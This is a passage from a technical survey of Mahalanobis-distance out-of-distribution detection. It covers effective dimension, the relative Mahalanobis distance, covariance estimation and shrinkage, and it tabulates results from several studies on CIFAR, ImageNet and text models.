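The participation ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d, the number of dimensions, if every direction has the same variance (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the covariance matrix's nonzero eigenvalues. Adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the matrix's rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio.

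The participation ratio also determines how strongly Euclidean distances concentrate. For Gaussian features, the squared Euclidean distance from the mean is a sum of independent terms, each with mean λ_i and variance 2λ_i². Its relative spread is therefore

√(2λ₁² + … + 2λ_d²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) = √(2/PR)

This is the formula for independent features of equal variance, with PR in place of d. The 2,000 features with variances 1/i in the previous section have a participation ratio of 41, so their distances vary about as much as those of 40 independent features of equal variance.

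Small samples make estimates of the participation ratio too low. For P examples with all features available, Chun and colleagues derive approximately 1/estimate = 1/P + 1/PR, where PR is the true participation ratio. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a class whose features had a true participation ratio of 512 would get an estimate of about 253. Chun and colleagues provide a corrected estimator that removes most of this error.

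The participation ratio describes the data as a whole, so it can be misleading when the data lie on a curved surface. A curve that winds through a hundred dimensions may have a high participation ratio, although a point on it can move in only one direction. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) instead uses the distances r₁, …, r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / (average of log(r_j/r_k) over j = 1, …, k)

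If the data locally fill m dimensions evenly, the number of points within radius r grows as r^m. A random neighbour then lies within a fraction t of r_k, the distance to the farthest neighbour, with probability t^m, and the average of log(r_j/r_k) is about −1/m. Half of the neighbours lie within 71% of r_k in two dimensions and within 97% in 20. In higher dimensions, the neighbour distances are therefore more alike, so the log ratios are closer to 0 and the LID is higher.

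In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) compute this estimate with k = 50 and average it over a data set. Noise can distort local estimates because it spreads points in every direction at short range. In a simulation by Chun and colleagues, the popular TwoNN estimator, which also uses nearest neighbours, greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy data.

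### What whitening gives up

Consider 512 features whose covariance matrix has 9 eigenvalues of 10 and 503 eigenvalues of 0.01. The eigenvalues add up to 95.03 and their squares to 900.05, so the participation ratio is 95.03²/900.05, or about 10, and Euclidean distance behaves as if the features had ten dimensions. Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after whitening, which makes every eigenvalue 1 and raises the participation ratio to 512. The relative spread of the squared distance is 45% before whitening and 6% after.

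Whether whitening helps or hurts depends on the directions in which the OOD inputs differ. A shift of 12.6 along one of the nine high-variance directions, which is 4 standard deviations, adds 160 to the squared Euclidean distance, whose standard deviation for ID inputs is 42. The same shift adds only 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, whose standard deviation is 32. A shift of 0.8 along one of the low-variance directions, which is 8 standard deviations, adds a negligible 0.64 to the squared Euclidean distance but 64 to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

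| Shift | Euclidean AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6 along a direction with variance 10 | about 95% | 64% |
| 0.8 along a direction with variance 0.01 | 50% | 91% |

Mahalanobis distance is thus more sensitive than Euclidean distance to small changes in low-variance directions, but it loses the low effective dimension that protects Euclidean distance from concentration. Li and Neykov prove that this protection holds more generally. If no direction has variance above σ² and the total variance is kσ², a test on squared Euclidean length detects any shift longer than a constant times k^(1/4)σ, however many dimensions there are. In this example, k is 9.5. Another thousand directions with variance 0.01 would raise k only to 10.5, but they would triple the number of dimensions that add noise to the Mahalanobis distance.

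## Which directions of the feature space carry the signal

In the last example, the Mahalanobis distance performed better or worse than the Euclidean distance depending on the direction in which the lorries differed from the horses. In practice, nobody knows beforehand in which directions unfamiliar inputs will deviate. Two studies measured which directions carry the signal in trained networks and reached opposite conclusions. One found it in the many directions where the training features hardly vary, and the other in the few where they vary most.

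### House numbers and the low-variance directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi took the Mahalanobis distance apart. Their partial Mahalanobis distance keeps the terms of the squared distance for a chosen set of principal directions and ignores the rest. They also defined a marginal Mahalanobis distance, which does without class labels. It uses the mean μ₀ of all the training features and the covariance matrix Σ₀ of the deviations from that one mean:

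D_0² = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Unlike the tied matrix Σ, Σ₀ includes the gaps between classes. The table gives their results for a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the house numbers of SVHN. Direction 1 has the highest variance and direction 512 the lowest.

| Distance from | Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Nearest class mean | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
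| Nearest class mean | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Single mean | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Single mean | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |

The first nine directions hold about 70% of the variance within classes, yet the score detects unfamiliar inputs slightly better without them. The class labels don't help either, since the score does exactly as well with a single mean as with a separate mean for each class.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then tested which directions matter for classification. A logistic regression on the first nine principal components classified 94.1% of the images correctly, the same as with all 512. A regression on components 10 to 512 classified only 20.5% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They conclude that the score detects house numbers through information that the classifier hardly uses.

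The 88.09% and 94.1% figures refer to different sets of nine directions. The 88.09% figure uses the eigenvectors of Σ, while the 94.1% figure uses those of Σ₀ because the classification test did not subtract the class means. Two figures that can be compared directly are the 20.5% accuracy and 93.94% AUROC for components 10 to 512 of Σ₀, and they support the conclusion just as well.

The comparison is weaker evidence about individual directions, because it sets 503 of them against nine. If each of the other 503 were as informative as the first nine, their combined AUROC would be practically 100%. The low-variance directions score higher here because there are more of them, and each is probably less informative than the first few.

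### Similar classes and the high-variance directions

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a harder pair, training a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and using CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set. The 120 directions with the highest variance added clearly more to the squared distance for OOD images than for ID images. The remaining directions added nearly equal amounts for both. These amounts make up a large part of the total, so they mask the difference in the first 120 directions, much as the extra dimensions masked a fixed shift. The score computed over all directions reached an AUROC of only 75%.

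Ren and colleagues also computed the partial distance for every possible cutoff. As they added directions from highest variance to lowest, the AUROC rose to 79.72% with 76 directions and then fell. It also fell as they left out the highest-variance directions and kept the rest. The marginal distance, which had matched the class-based score on house numbers, scored 52.88% here, barely better than guessing.

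Keeping only the top 76 directions would not be a fair fix, because choosing that number required the OOD test images. Ren and colleagues looked for a correction with no hyperparameters to tune.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts the marginal distance from the distance to each class mean:

RMD_k = D_k² − D_0²

The OOD score is the smallest RMD_k over all classes. D_0² is the same for every class, so subtracting it does not change which class is nearest. The detector needs to store only one more mean and covariance matrix.

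RMD is a likelihood ratio in disguise. Let p_k be the Gaussian density with mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ, and p_0 the one with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀. Taking logarithms of both densities and subtracting gives

log p_k(z) − log p_0(z) = −½ (D_k² − D_0²) + ½ log(det Σ₀ / det Σ)

The last term is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. A low RMD means the best class fits the input much better than a general model of the training data does. If a picture of a horse is odd in a way unrelated to its species, such as having an unusual background, both densities drop and their effects on the RMD largely cancel.

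Some of the same researchers had earlier used this idea to correct the densities of generative models, using a second model for the background. The idea doesn't depend on Gaussians. When Ren and colleagues replaced both densities with normalizing flows fitted to the CIFAR-100 features, the ratio reached an AUROC of 78.34%, compared with 76.10% for the class density alone.

### What the subtraction cancels

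The effect of the subtraction is easiest to see after whitening with Σ, which gives the features variance 1 within classes in every direction. The overall covariance matrix then becomes

Σ₀ = I + B

where I is the identity matrix and B is the covariance matrix of the class means, weighted by class size. Measured from the overall mean, the K weighted class means add up to zero. The last one therefore follows from the others, and together they span at most K − 1 directions. B has positive eigenvalues b_j along those directions and zero along all others.

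Let x_j be the input's coordinate along the j-th eigenvector of B, and a_j the coordinate of the class mean, both measured from the overall mean. Direction j then contributes (x_j − a_j)² to D_k² and x_j²/(1 + b_j) to D_0². Where b_j is zero, all the class means coincide, so a_j is zero and both contributions equal x_j². They cancel exactly, and what remains is

RMD_k = sum of (x_j − a_j)² − x_j²/(1 + b_j) over the directions with b_j > 0

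RMD therefore uses at most K − 1 dimensions, however many features the network has. This holds for the estimated matrices as well as the true ones, because Σ₀ = Σ + B is an identity about the training data. (A constant added to the diagonals before inversion leaves the cancellation exact only if it is added to both.)

For the ten animal species and 512 features, RMD keeps nine directions and drops 503. Suppose lorries are shifted from horses by 8 standard deviations, the class means are far apart, and the shift brings the lorries no closer to another species. The plain score has an AUROC of about 91% whether the shift lies within the nine directions or outside them. RMD exceeds 99.9% if the shift lies within them, but is at 50% if it lies outside, because the shift then does not affect its score. RMD also does worse than the plain score when the difference is spread thinly over all directions.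 If the lorries instead have 10% more variance in each, the plain score reaches 86% and RMD only about 55%.

Ren and colleagues built a simulation that fits the first case. Two classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first of 1,024 features and a shared mean of 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. The OOD points have a first feature centred at −3 or 3, which is 8 standard deviations from the nearer class mean. The plain score had an AUROC of 83.13%, close to the 83.4% predicted by the fixed-shift formula. RMD, which uses a single direction when there are two classes, separated the groups perfectly. The formula above gives an average RMD of 0 for familiar points and about 56 for OOD points.

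The cancellation also explains why Kamoi and Kobayashi found that class labels made no difference. Since D_k² equals D_0² plus RMD_k, the class-based and single-mean distances can differ in at most nine of the network's 512 directions. On house numbers, the result depended on the other 503 directions. With CIFAR-100, the two distances can differ in 99 directions, and the class-based score was 22 points better.

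### Where RMD gains and where it does not

The table gives AUROCs from Ren and colleagues. The genomics test uses short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, with sixty other classes as OOD. CLINC contains user requests sorted by intent. ViT is an image transformer, and BERT is a language model. "Pre-trained" means the network learned from other data, or without labels, and received no training on the ID classes, so it has no softmax confidence for them.

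| Network | ID data and OOD data | Plain | RMD | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Convolutional network | Genomics | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| ViT, pre-trained | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | none |
| BERT, pre-trained | CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | none |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
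| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

RMD helped most on networks that had not been trained on the ID classes. Their features describe much that is unrelated to those classes, which adds noise to the plain score. Fine-tuning removed most of the benefit, and the plain score did slightly better than RMD on the fine-tuned ViT. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves few features that do not separate ID from OOD inputs. RMD ignores at least 669 of the ViT's 768 directions, so the plain score's better result suggests that some of those directions came to carry signal during fine-tuning.

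Part of the large gain on genomics comes from the plain score getting worse during training. Its AUROC fell from 66.19% after 50,000 steps to 53.10% after 500,000, even though the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. RMD's AUROC rose along with the accuracy and then levelled off. This stability is part of RMD's advantage, because nobody can pick the best stopping point without OOD data.

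RMD gained only 0.02 to 2.5 points over softmax confidence. The derivation suggests that the gain is small because, in the Gaussian model, both scores depend only on the whitened features in the K − 1 dimensions spanned by the differences between class means. RMD still grows with distance within those dimensions, which softmax confidence does not, but unlike the plain Mahalanobis score, it does not detect deviations outside them.

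Kamoi and Kobayashi had drawn the opposite conclusion from their results on house numbers (SVHN). Because the plain score used information that softmax lacked, they combined the marginal distance with ODIN, the softmax-based detector. They tuned the combination on SVHN and tested it on TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs. Adding ODIN raised the AUROC from 89.4% to 96.4% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 85.1% to 70.0% for one trained on CIFAR-100.

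### When classes outnumber features

ImageNet has a thousand classes, while many networks trained on it have only 768 features. The class means can then differ along every direction, so every b_j can be positive and nothing need cancel exactly. RMD becomes a reweighting. Collecting the terms in x_j² gives that direction a weight of

1 − 1/(1 + b_j) = b_j/(1 + b_j)

The weight is 91% for b_j = 10 and 9% for b_j = 0.1. Directions in which the classes hardly differ still contribute little to RMD, but they now have some effect on it.

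*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports both scores for three ImageNet networks, on the same near and far sets as OpenOOD v1.5.

| Network | Features | Near, plain | Near, RMD | Far, plain | Far, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 55.4% | 76.7% | 74.1% | 86.2% |
| Swin-T | 768 | 75.2% | 78.2% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% | 92.6% |

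The large gain is on ResNet-50, the only one of the three networks with more features than classes. At least 1,049 of its feature directions cancel. The gain extends to far OOD, so on this network the noise in the cancelled directions hurt detection more than their signal helped. The gain could also have another explanation, because dividing each feature vector by its length, without any subtraction, raised ResNet-50's near-OOD AUROC to 74.7%.

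Janiak and colleagues compared the scores on 22 ImageNet models, most of them with fewer features than classes. They describe RMD as consistently better, but in their full results its FPR95, averaged over five OOD sets, was lower on 15 models and higher on seven. The largest gains were on models trained on a bigger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, and never fine-tuned on the standard thousand. For one such model, EVA02, the average FPR95 fell from 56.5% to 36.7%.

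RMD had the lower FPR95 for 17 of the 22 models on one near-OOD set, NINCO, but the higher FPR95 for 17 of the 22 on the other, SSB-hard. The NINCO result should count for more because SSB-hard contains ImageNet objects.

RMD failed most clearly on DINOv2, a model trained without labels, where it raised FPR95 on NINCO from 42.4% to 57.7%. If DINOv2's class means differ little compared with the spread within classes, every b_j is small and RMD discounts nearly every direction. But RMD lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 69.1% to 51.5% for the version of EVA02 trained without class labels, so the absence of labels cannot fully explain the failure.

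### Far inputs, near inputs and the two studies

The two studies used different networks, numbers of classes and cutoffs between high and low variance, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The kind of OOD input explains much of the contrast. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the single-mean distance matches the class-based distance on house numbers, at 93.92%. On CIFAR-100 images, the single-mean distance reaches 83.81% and the class-based distance 88.49%. Class information therefore helps when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images.

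A plausible explanation is that images of house numbers differ from photographs of animals in texture, edges and lighting, which shifts the features slightly in very many directions. A donkey photographed in an ordinary field differs from the horses and sheep only in its combination of the features that distinguish species, and those features vary strongly across the training set.

The evidence that directions outside the class subspace carry the signal is strongest when all the training classes share one domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain collections, including tissue slides, satellite images and rocks. What all the classes have in common doesn't help a classifier tell them apart, so most of the variance ended up in a small class subspace. Images from other domains still had a larger average component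 outside that subspace than familiar images did, in 38 of 40 training splits. RMD would discard nearly all of this component. On the yoga-pose collection, which has four training classes, it would keep at most three of 2,048 directions.

They also found that one model can perform very differently on the two tasks. A detector using DINOv2 features without further training accepted only 1% of images from other domains, but 81% of images from held-out classes in the same domain.

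Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how widely an input's deviation from its class mean spreads over the principal directions. Their measure applies the formula of the participation ratio to the squared deviations of a single input. A higher value means that more of the deviation lies outside the few high-variance directions. For skin-lesion images, it was 8.5 for familiar inputs, 12.9 for near OOD and 35 to 76 for far OOD. On ImageNet the groups overlapped:

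| Images | Kind | Directions sharing the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ID | 35 |
| SSB-hard | near | 40 |
| NINCO | near | 53 |
| iNaturalist | far | 47 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 58 |
| Textures | far | 68 |

Every OOD set spreads more widely than the ID images, but the plant images of iNaturalist, a far-OOD set, spread less than the near-OOD images of NINCO. With training data as varied as ImageNet, the label "far" does not reliably indicate which directions carry the signal. *MaRS* (2026) reports a moderate difference of the same kind in feature residuals, with OOD inputs deviating 1.64 times as much, relative to the ID variance, in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

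Shin and Kim ran a more direct test of the class-specific directions for near OOD. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each class, they selected the 16 directions that its images activate most and computed a Mahalanobis distance within them, using that class's own covariance matrix. They added this distance, at half weight, to a Mahalanobis score on length-normalised features.

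On ResNet-50, the near-OOD AUROC rose from 74.7% to 78.2%, and on ViT-B/16 from 79.9% to 81.2%. With 16 random directions per class, the scores were 74.5% and 79.6%, slightly below the original baselines. The near-OOD signal therefore depends on choosing directions that matter to the predicted class. Using a tied covariance matrix instead of a separate one for each class gave only 74.8% on ResNet-50, so the choice of covariance matrix matters too.

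The same 16 directions are less useful for detecting some far inputs. On transformer networks, distance measured within them had an AUROC of about 89% on iNaturalist but only 74% to 78% on Textures. Shin and Kim explain that close-ups of a surface contain no object or scene, so they deviate little within the predicted class's directions. This fits Lee and Kang's finding that deviations are spread more widely for Textures than for any other ImageNet test set.

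There are exceptions to this pattern. ReMaD discards the directions of lowest variance, yet it made its largest gains on far OOD, where the house-number results would suggest a loss. Low-variance directions can carry signal and still hurt detection if the detector estimates their variances badly. RMD also doesn't capture all of the near-OOD signal, since *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance matrix improves both the plain Mahalanobis score and RMD.

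### Adding directions one at a time

Janiak and colleagues looked for a general pattern across modern image models. For each principal direction, they took its average contribution to the squared distance for OOD images and subtracted the average for ID images. They then computed the FPR95 for the plain, marginal and relative distances as they added directions, once from highest variance to lowest and once in the reverse order.

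No single cutoff suited all models. Some reached their best FPR95 with few directions, while others needed nearly all of them. A ViT trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet did best with only the lower half of the spectrum. In models with CLIP training, OOD images were far from familiar images of every class, so the single-mean distance worked well for these models, as it had on house numbers. Detection with other models depended heavily on the directions that separate classes.

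A large gap between the average distances of familiar and OOD images did not guarantee good detection. For all three distances, this gap was larger for BEiTv2 fine-tuned on the thousand ImageNet classes than for BEiTv2 fine-tuned on the 21,000-class version. Yet the thousand-class model's average FPR95 was only slightly lower with the plain score (40.2% against 43.6%) and was higher with RMD (39.1% against 33.1%). One possible reason is that the gap ignores the spread around each average. A few extreme OOD images can raise the OOD average while most still overlap with the familiar ones.

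The ViT that did best with its low-variance half also improved with RMD, from an average FPR95 of 53.2% to 39.8%. RMD gives more weight to directions that separate classes, and these can have low variance within classes, even though Ren and colleagues had found the useful directions at the high-variance end. The weight depends on b_j, the ratio of the variance between class means to the variance within classes. For example, a direction with variance 0.1 between classes and 0.01 within them has b_j = 10 and keeps 91% of its weight, while one with variance 1 between classes and 10 within them has b_j = 0.1 and keeps only 9%.

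## Estimating and inverting the covariance matrix

Much of the argument so far assumed that the detector uses the true covariance matrix. A real detector has to estimate the matrix from training features and then invert it, which can go wrong in three ways. There may be too few examples for an accurate estimate. The matrix may be nearly singular, meaning that the features barely vary in some directions, so tiny errors in those directions become large errors in the distance. Or one shared matrix may be the wrong model of the classes, which more data will not fix.

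### Too few examples

Suppose n feature vectors come from a single Gaussian class in d dimensions. Let z̄ be their average and S their estimated covariance matrix, the average of (z_i − z̄)(z_i − z̄)ᵀ. The squared distances of these training points average exactly d, as shown earlier. A new point from the same class has a larger squared distance on average because it was not used to compute S. Invertible linear transformations don't change the distance, so we can assume that the true covariance matrix is the identity I.

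1. The average z̄ has variance 1/n in each direction, so the deviation of a fresh point from z̄ has variance 1 + 1/n.
2. For Gaussian data, nS follows a Wishart distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. By a standard result, the average of its inverse is I/(n − d − 2), so S⁻¹ averages n/(n − d − 2) times I.
3. The fresh point is independent of S, so the two factors multiply. The mean squared distance is d · (1 + 1/n) · n/(n − d − 2), or

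(n + 1)d / (n − d − 2)

The inverse is too large because the estimated eigenvalues are too spread out. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) explain in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that the largest are biased upwards and the smallest downwards. With d = 2,000, n = 5,000 and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimates run from about 0.14 to 2.7. Because the distance calculation divides by these estimates, the smallest ones inflate the distance more than the largest ones reduce it.

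| n, with d = 2,000 | Training points, mean D² | Fresh points, mean D² | Fresh points, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,336 | 136 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,223 | 74 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,083 | 67 |

Maciejewski and colleagues found this gap by simulation. They concluded that at d = 2,000 a detector can recognize OOD inputs only beyond an unsquared distance of about 62 with 5,000 training points, or 50 with 20,000. The squared cut-offs, 3,844 and 2,500, are both about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean squared distance of fresh points. A robust estimator, designed to ignore outliers, widened the gap.

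The inflation affects the ranking less than the threshold, because the distances of OOD inputs grow too. For a shift of fixed length, the difference between the mean scores grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − d/n), while the standard deviation grows by that factor to the power 3/2. The ratio of the difference to the standard deviation is therefore multiplied by about √(1 − d/n). For a shift of 8 at d = 2,000, the AUROC drops from 76% with the true matrix to 71% with n = 5,000. The same factor explains why the separation that Maciejewski and colleagues measured with 5,000 points was smaller than the known-covariance formula predicts. The corrected formula predicts the 39 standard errors they found, and for 20,000 and 50,000 points it is also within one standard error of their measurements.

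The method does fail when n is close to d. In another of their simulations, two classes with 1,000 training points each shared one covariance matrix in 2,000 dimensions. After subtracting the two class means, the estimated matrix has at most 1,998 nonzero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse. The Mahalanobis score performed at chance, while the local outlier factor, which needs no covariance matrix, stayed above 80%.

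On real features, the size of the estimation error did not determine which detector worked best. The table gives AUROCs from Maciejewski and colleagues for a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The diagonal version uses only the variance of each feature, estimated separately for each class.

| ID data, OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Tied | Full, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
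| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

No version was best on every measure. The distances of CIFAR-10 training and test images differed by 40 standard errors with per-class matrices and by 9 with the tied matrix, but the per-class version was nearly eight points better on CIFAR-100 images.

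For ImageNet, sampling error in a tied covariance matrix is negligible. With 1.2 million images, a thousand class means and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the Gaussian calculation gives fresh images a mean squared distance of about 2,055, a tenth of a standard deviation above the 2,048 expected without sampling error. The near-OOD AUROC of 55% on that network must therefore have another cause. The same is true of the 59% on CIFAR-100, where 50,000 images and 512 features give a mean of about 519 instead of 512.

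Sampling error matters most when the training set is very small. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a language model with 768 features to sort user requests, using five examples of each of twelve kinds. Estimating the covariance matrix from those 60 examples gave an AUROC of 85.0%. Estimating it from 30,000 examples, without retraining the network, raised the AUROC to 98.9%. The network had learned useful features from very few examples, but the covariance estimate had limited detection. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, which is still fewer than the number of features.

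### A nearly singular matrix

The condition number of a covariance matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. When an eigenvalue is very small, even a small error in the feature vector along its eigenvector can affect the score. For example, if the eigenvalue is 10⁻⁶, a random error of 0.001 adds 0.001²/10⁻⁶ = 1 to the squared distance on average, as much as a familiar input's ordinary variation in that direction. Errors of this size in 500 such directions would add 500, nearly doubling the typical score of a network with 512 features.

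Errors of this size are realistic, since storing a number between 1 and 2 in two bytes can change it by about 0.0005. If the training features had the same errors, the estimated variances would include them and the eigenvalues would not be so small. The danger is greatest when a detector is fitted at one precision and used at another.

Computing the matrix also introduces rounding errors. Four-byte numbers carry about seven significant digits, so if the largest eigenvalue is 10, rounding can alter the small ones by about 10⁻⁶. An eigenvalue of that size may come out doubled, zero or negative. Eight-byte numbers carry about sixteen digits and avoid most of these errors. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, Guo and colleagues tested a rival detector based on whitening, and it returned "not a number" instead of scores on the features of two networks.

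The usual remedies all change the weight of a direction with variance λ in the sum for D². Here m is the average eigenvalue.

| Method | Weight of a direction |
|---|---|
| Plain inverse | 1/λ |
| Pseudo-inverse | 1/λ, or 0 if λ is zero up to rounding |
| Dropping directions | 1/λ for the largest eigenvalues, 0 for the rest |
| Ridge term c | 1/(λ + c) |
| Shrinkage with intensity ρ | 1/((1 − ρ)λ + ρm) |

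A pseudo-inverse makes the distance computable but handles directions with little variance badly. With 60 examples and 768 features, at most 59 directions have nonzero estimated variance. A deviation along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 709, adds nothing to the distance, however large it is, while directions with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues still get their full, inflated weight.

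Dropping directions removes this inflation, but it also removes any signal in those directions. To choose between keeping 95% and 99% of the variance in ReMaD, Bolluyt and Comaniciu look at the last direction needed to reach 95%. If its variance is below 1% of the largest eigenvalue, they keep 99%. This rule needs no OOD data. The AUROC gains on near OOD for ImageNet were small, and FPR95 changed by less than one point on all three models.

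*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* likewise cut the number of dimensions by up to 90% while keeping 99.5% of the information in the features. The smaller matrices made it practical to fit distributions more general than Gaussians with a tied covariance, and these improved detection.

A ridge term adds a constant c to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inversion, which limits the weight of any direction to 1/c. With c = 0 the score is the Mahalanobis distance, and for very large c it ranks inputs as Euclidean distance does. Rajasekaran and colleagues use c = 1 on features standardized to variance 1, a value they picked after comparing AUROCs on test sets.

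Shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity:

S* = (1 − ρ)S + ρmI

It ranks inputs exactly as a ridge term of ρm/(1 − ρ) would. Ledoit and Wolf worked out the ρ that minimizes the expected squared error of S*, which is

ρ = β²/(α² + β²)

where β² is the expected squared error of S and α² is the squared distance between the true matrix and mI. They also gave a way to estimate ρ from the data. If S is accurate, β² is small and the formula leaves S almost unchanged. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) adopted this estimator for anomaly detection because the plain estimate is unstable unless n is much larger than d.

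The effect on detection depends on the direction of the shift. In the earlier example with 512 features, nine eigenvalues are 10 and 503 are 0.01. The average eigenvalue is 0.186, so even ρ = 0.1 nearly triples the variance assigned to a low-variance direction, from 0.01 to 0.028. The approximate AUROCs below are for the same two shifts as before and assume that the true covariance matrix is known.

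| Shrinkage ρ | Shift of 12.6 where variance is 10 | Shift of 0.8 where variance is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Mahalanobis) | 64% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 70% |
| 1 (Euclidean) | 95% | 50% |

A little shrinkage barely weakens detection along the low-variance directions here, because it reduces the signal and the noise in them together. It greatly improves detection along the high-variance directions, where noise from the 503 low-variance directions had masked the shift.

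The Ledoit–Wolf formula is not designed to find this compromise. For Gaussian features with these eigenvalues, it would give a ρ of about 16% with 60 examples, 10% with 100, and 0.02% with 50,000. On a large training set it therefore leaves the Mahalanobis score almost unchanged, even where more shrinkage would help. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) also describes limits to what this estimator can correct when the signal is concentrated in high-variance directions.

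When examples are few, alternatives to the pseudo-inverse improve detection. For the user requests above, Talur and colleagues compared estimators on repeated samples of five examples per kind. The pseudo-inverse gave an AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 93.9% for a diagonal matrix, 94.3% for Ledoit–Wolf and 94.4% for a fixed ρ of 0.1. Softmax confidence reached 92.1%. Another collection had 150 kinds of request with ten examples of each, or 1,500 examples for 768 features, and all four estimators scored between 95.7% and 96.1% on it.

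The best amount of regularization also varies by task. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) tried ridge terms from 0.0001 to 1 on standardized features of a language model. Raising the ridge from the smallest value to the largest lowered the AUROC for jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, from 85% to 71% in one test split and from 66% to 48% in the other. For toxic and hateful text, the AUROC was below 50% at every setting in both splits.

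### One covariance matrix or many

A tied covariance matrix uses all the training data but assumes that every class has the same covariance. Linderman, Cowan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, using the thousand classes of ImageNet and the 128 leading directions of a ViT-B/16's feature space. The classes' covariance matrices differed systematically more than sampling error would produce if all classes shared one matrix. A class with above-average variance in one direction also tended to have above-average variance in most others.

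Separate matrices can describe such differences, but each must be estimated from one class alone. With 1,200 images per class and 768 features, the squared distance of a new Gaussian point would average about 2,145 instead of 768. With a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the matrices would have no inverse, because each class would have fewer images than features. A diagonal matrix needs only d variances per class but ignores correlations. Linderman and colleagues reduce the effect of ignoring them by first rotating the features so that the average within-class covariance matrix is diagonal.

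Their hierarchical model lies between the tied and separate versions. A prior distribution centres each class's matrix on the tied matrix Σ, and the resulting estimate is roughly

Σ_k ≈ (νΣ + N_k S_k) / (ν + N_k)

where S_k is the class's own estimated matrix, N_k its number of examples and ν the strength of the prior. With ν = N_k, the two matrices count equally. This is also a form of shrinkage, but towards the average class instead of a round cloud. An iterative algorithm learns ν from how much the classes differ. Linderman and colleagues built three versions. One has full matrices and another diagonal ones. The third, a "coupled" diagonal version, gives each class an extra factor that scales all its variances together.

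The scores come from a Dirichlet process mixture, a model that always leaves some probability for a class not yet seen. A new input z belongs to class k with a weight of N_k p(z | k), and to an unseen class with a weight of α p(z). Here p(z) is the density averaged over all the classes the prior allows, and α sets how readily the model expects new ones. The score for familiarity is

log of the sum over k of (N_k/N) · p(z | k)/p(z)

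RMD also uses a ratio of class density to background density, but only for the best class. Linderman and colleagues proved that, with a tied matrix, the two scores agree up to rescaling, a constant and an error of little more than log K. The result requires many examples per class and classes that are compact relative to the overall spread. On the CIFAR sets, the AUROCs of the tied model and RMD were within 0.01 points of each other. This agreement gives RMD a second justification, as an approximate test for whether an input comes from a new class.

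The table gives AUROCs for an 18-layer ResNet on the CIFAR sets and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

| ID data and OOD group | RMD | Full | Diagonal | Coupled diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 89.8% | 90.6% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 92.4% | 93.5% | 90.9% | 90.7% |
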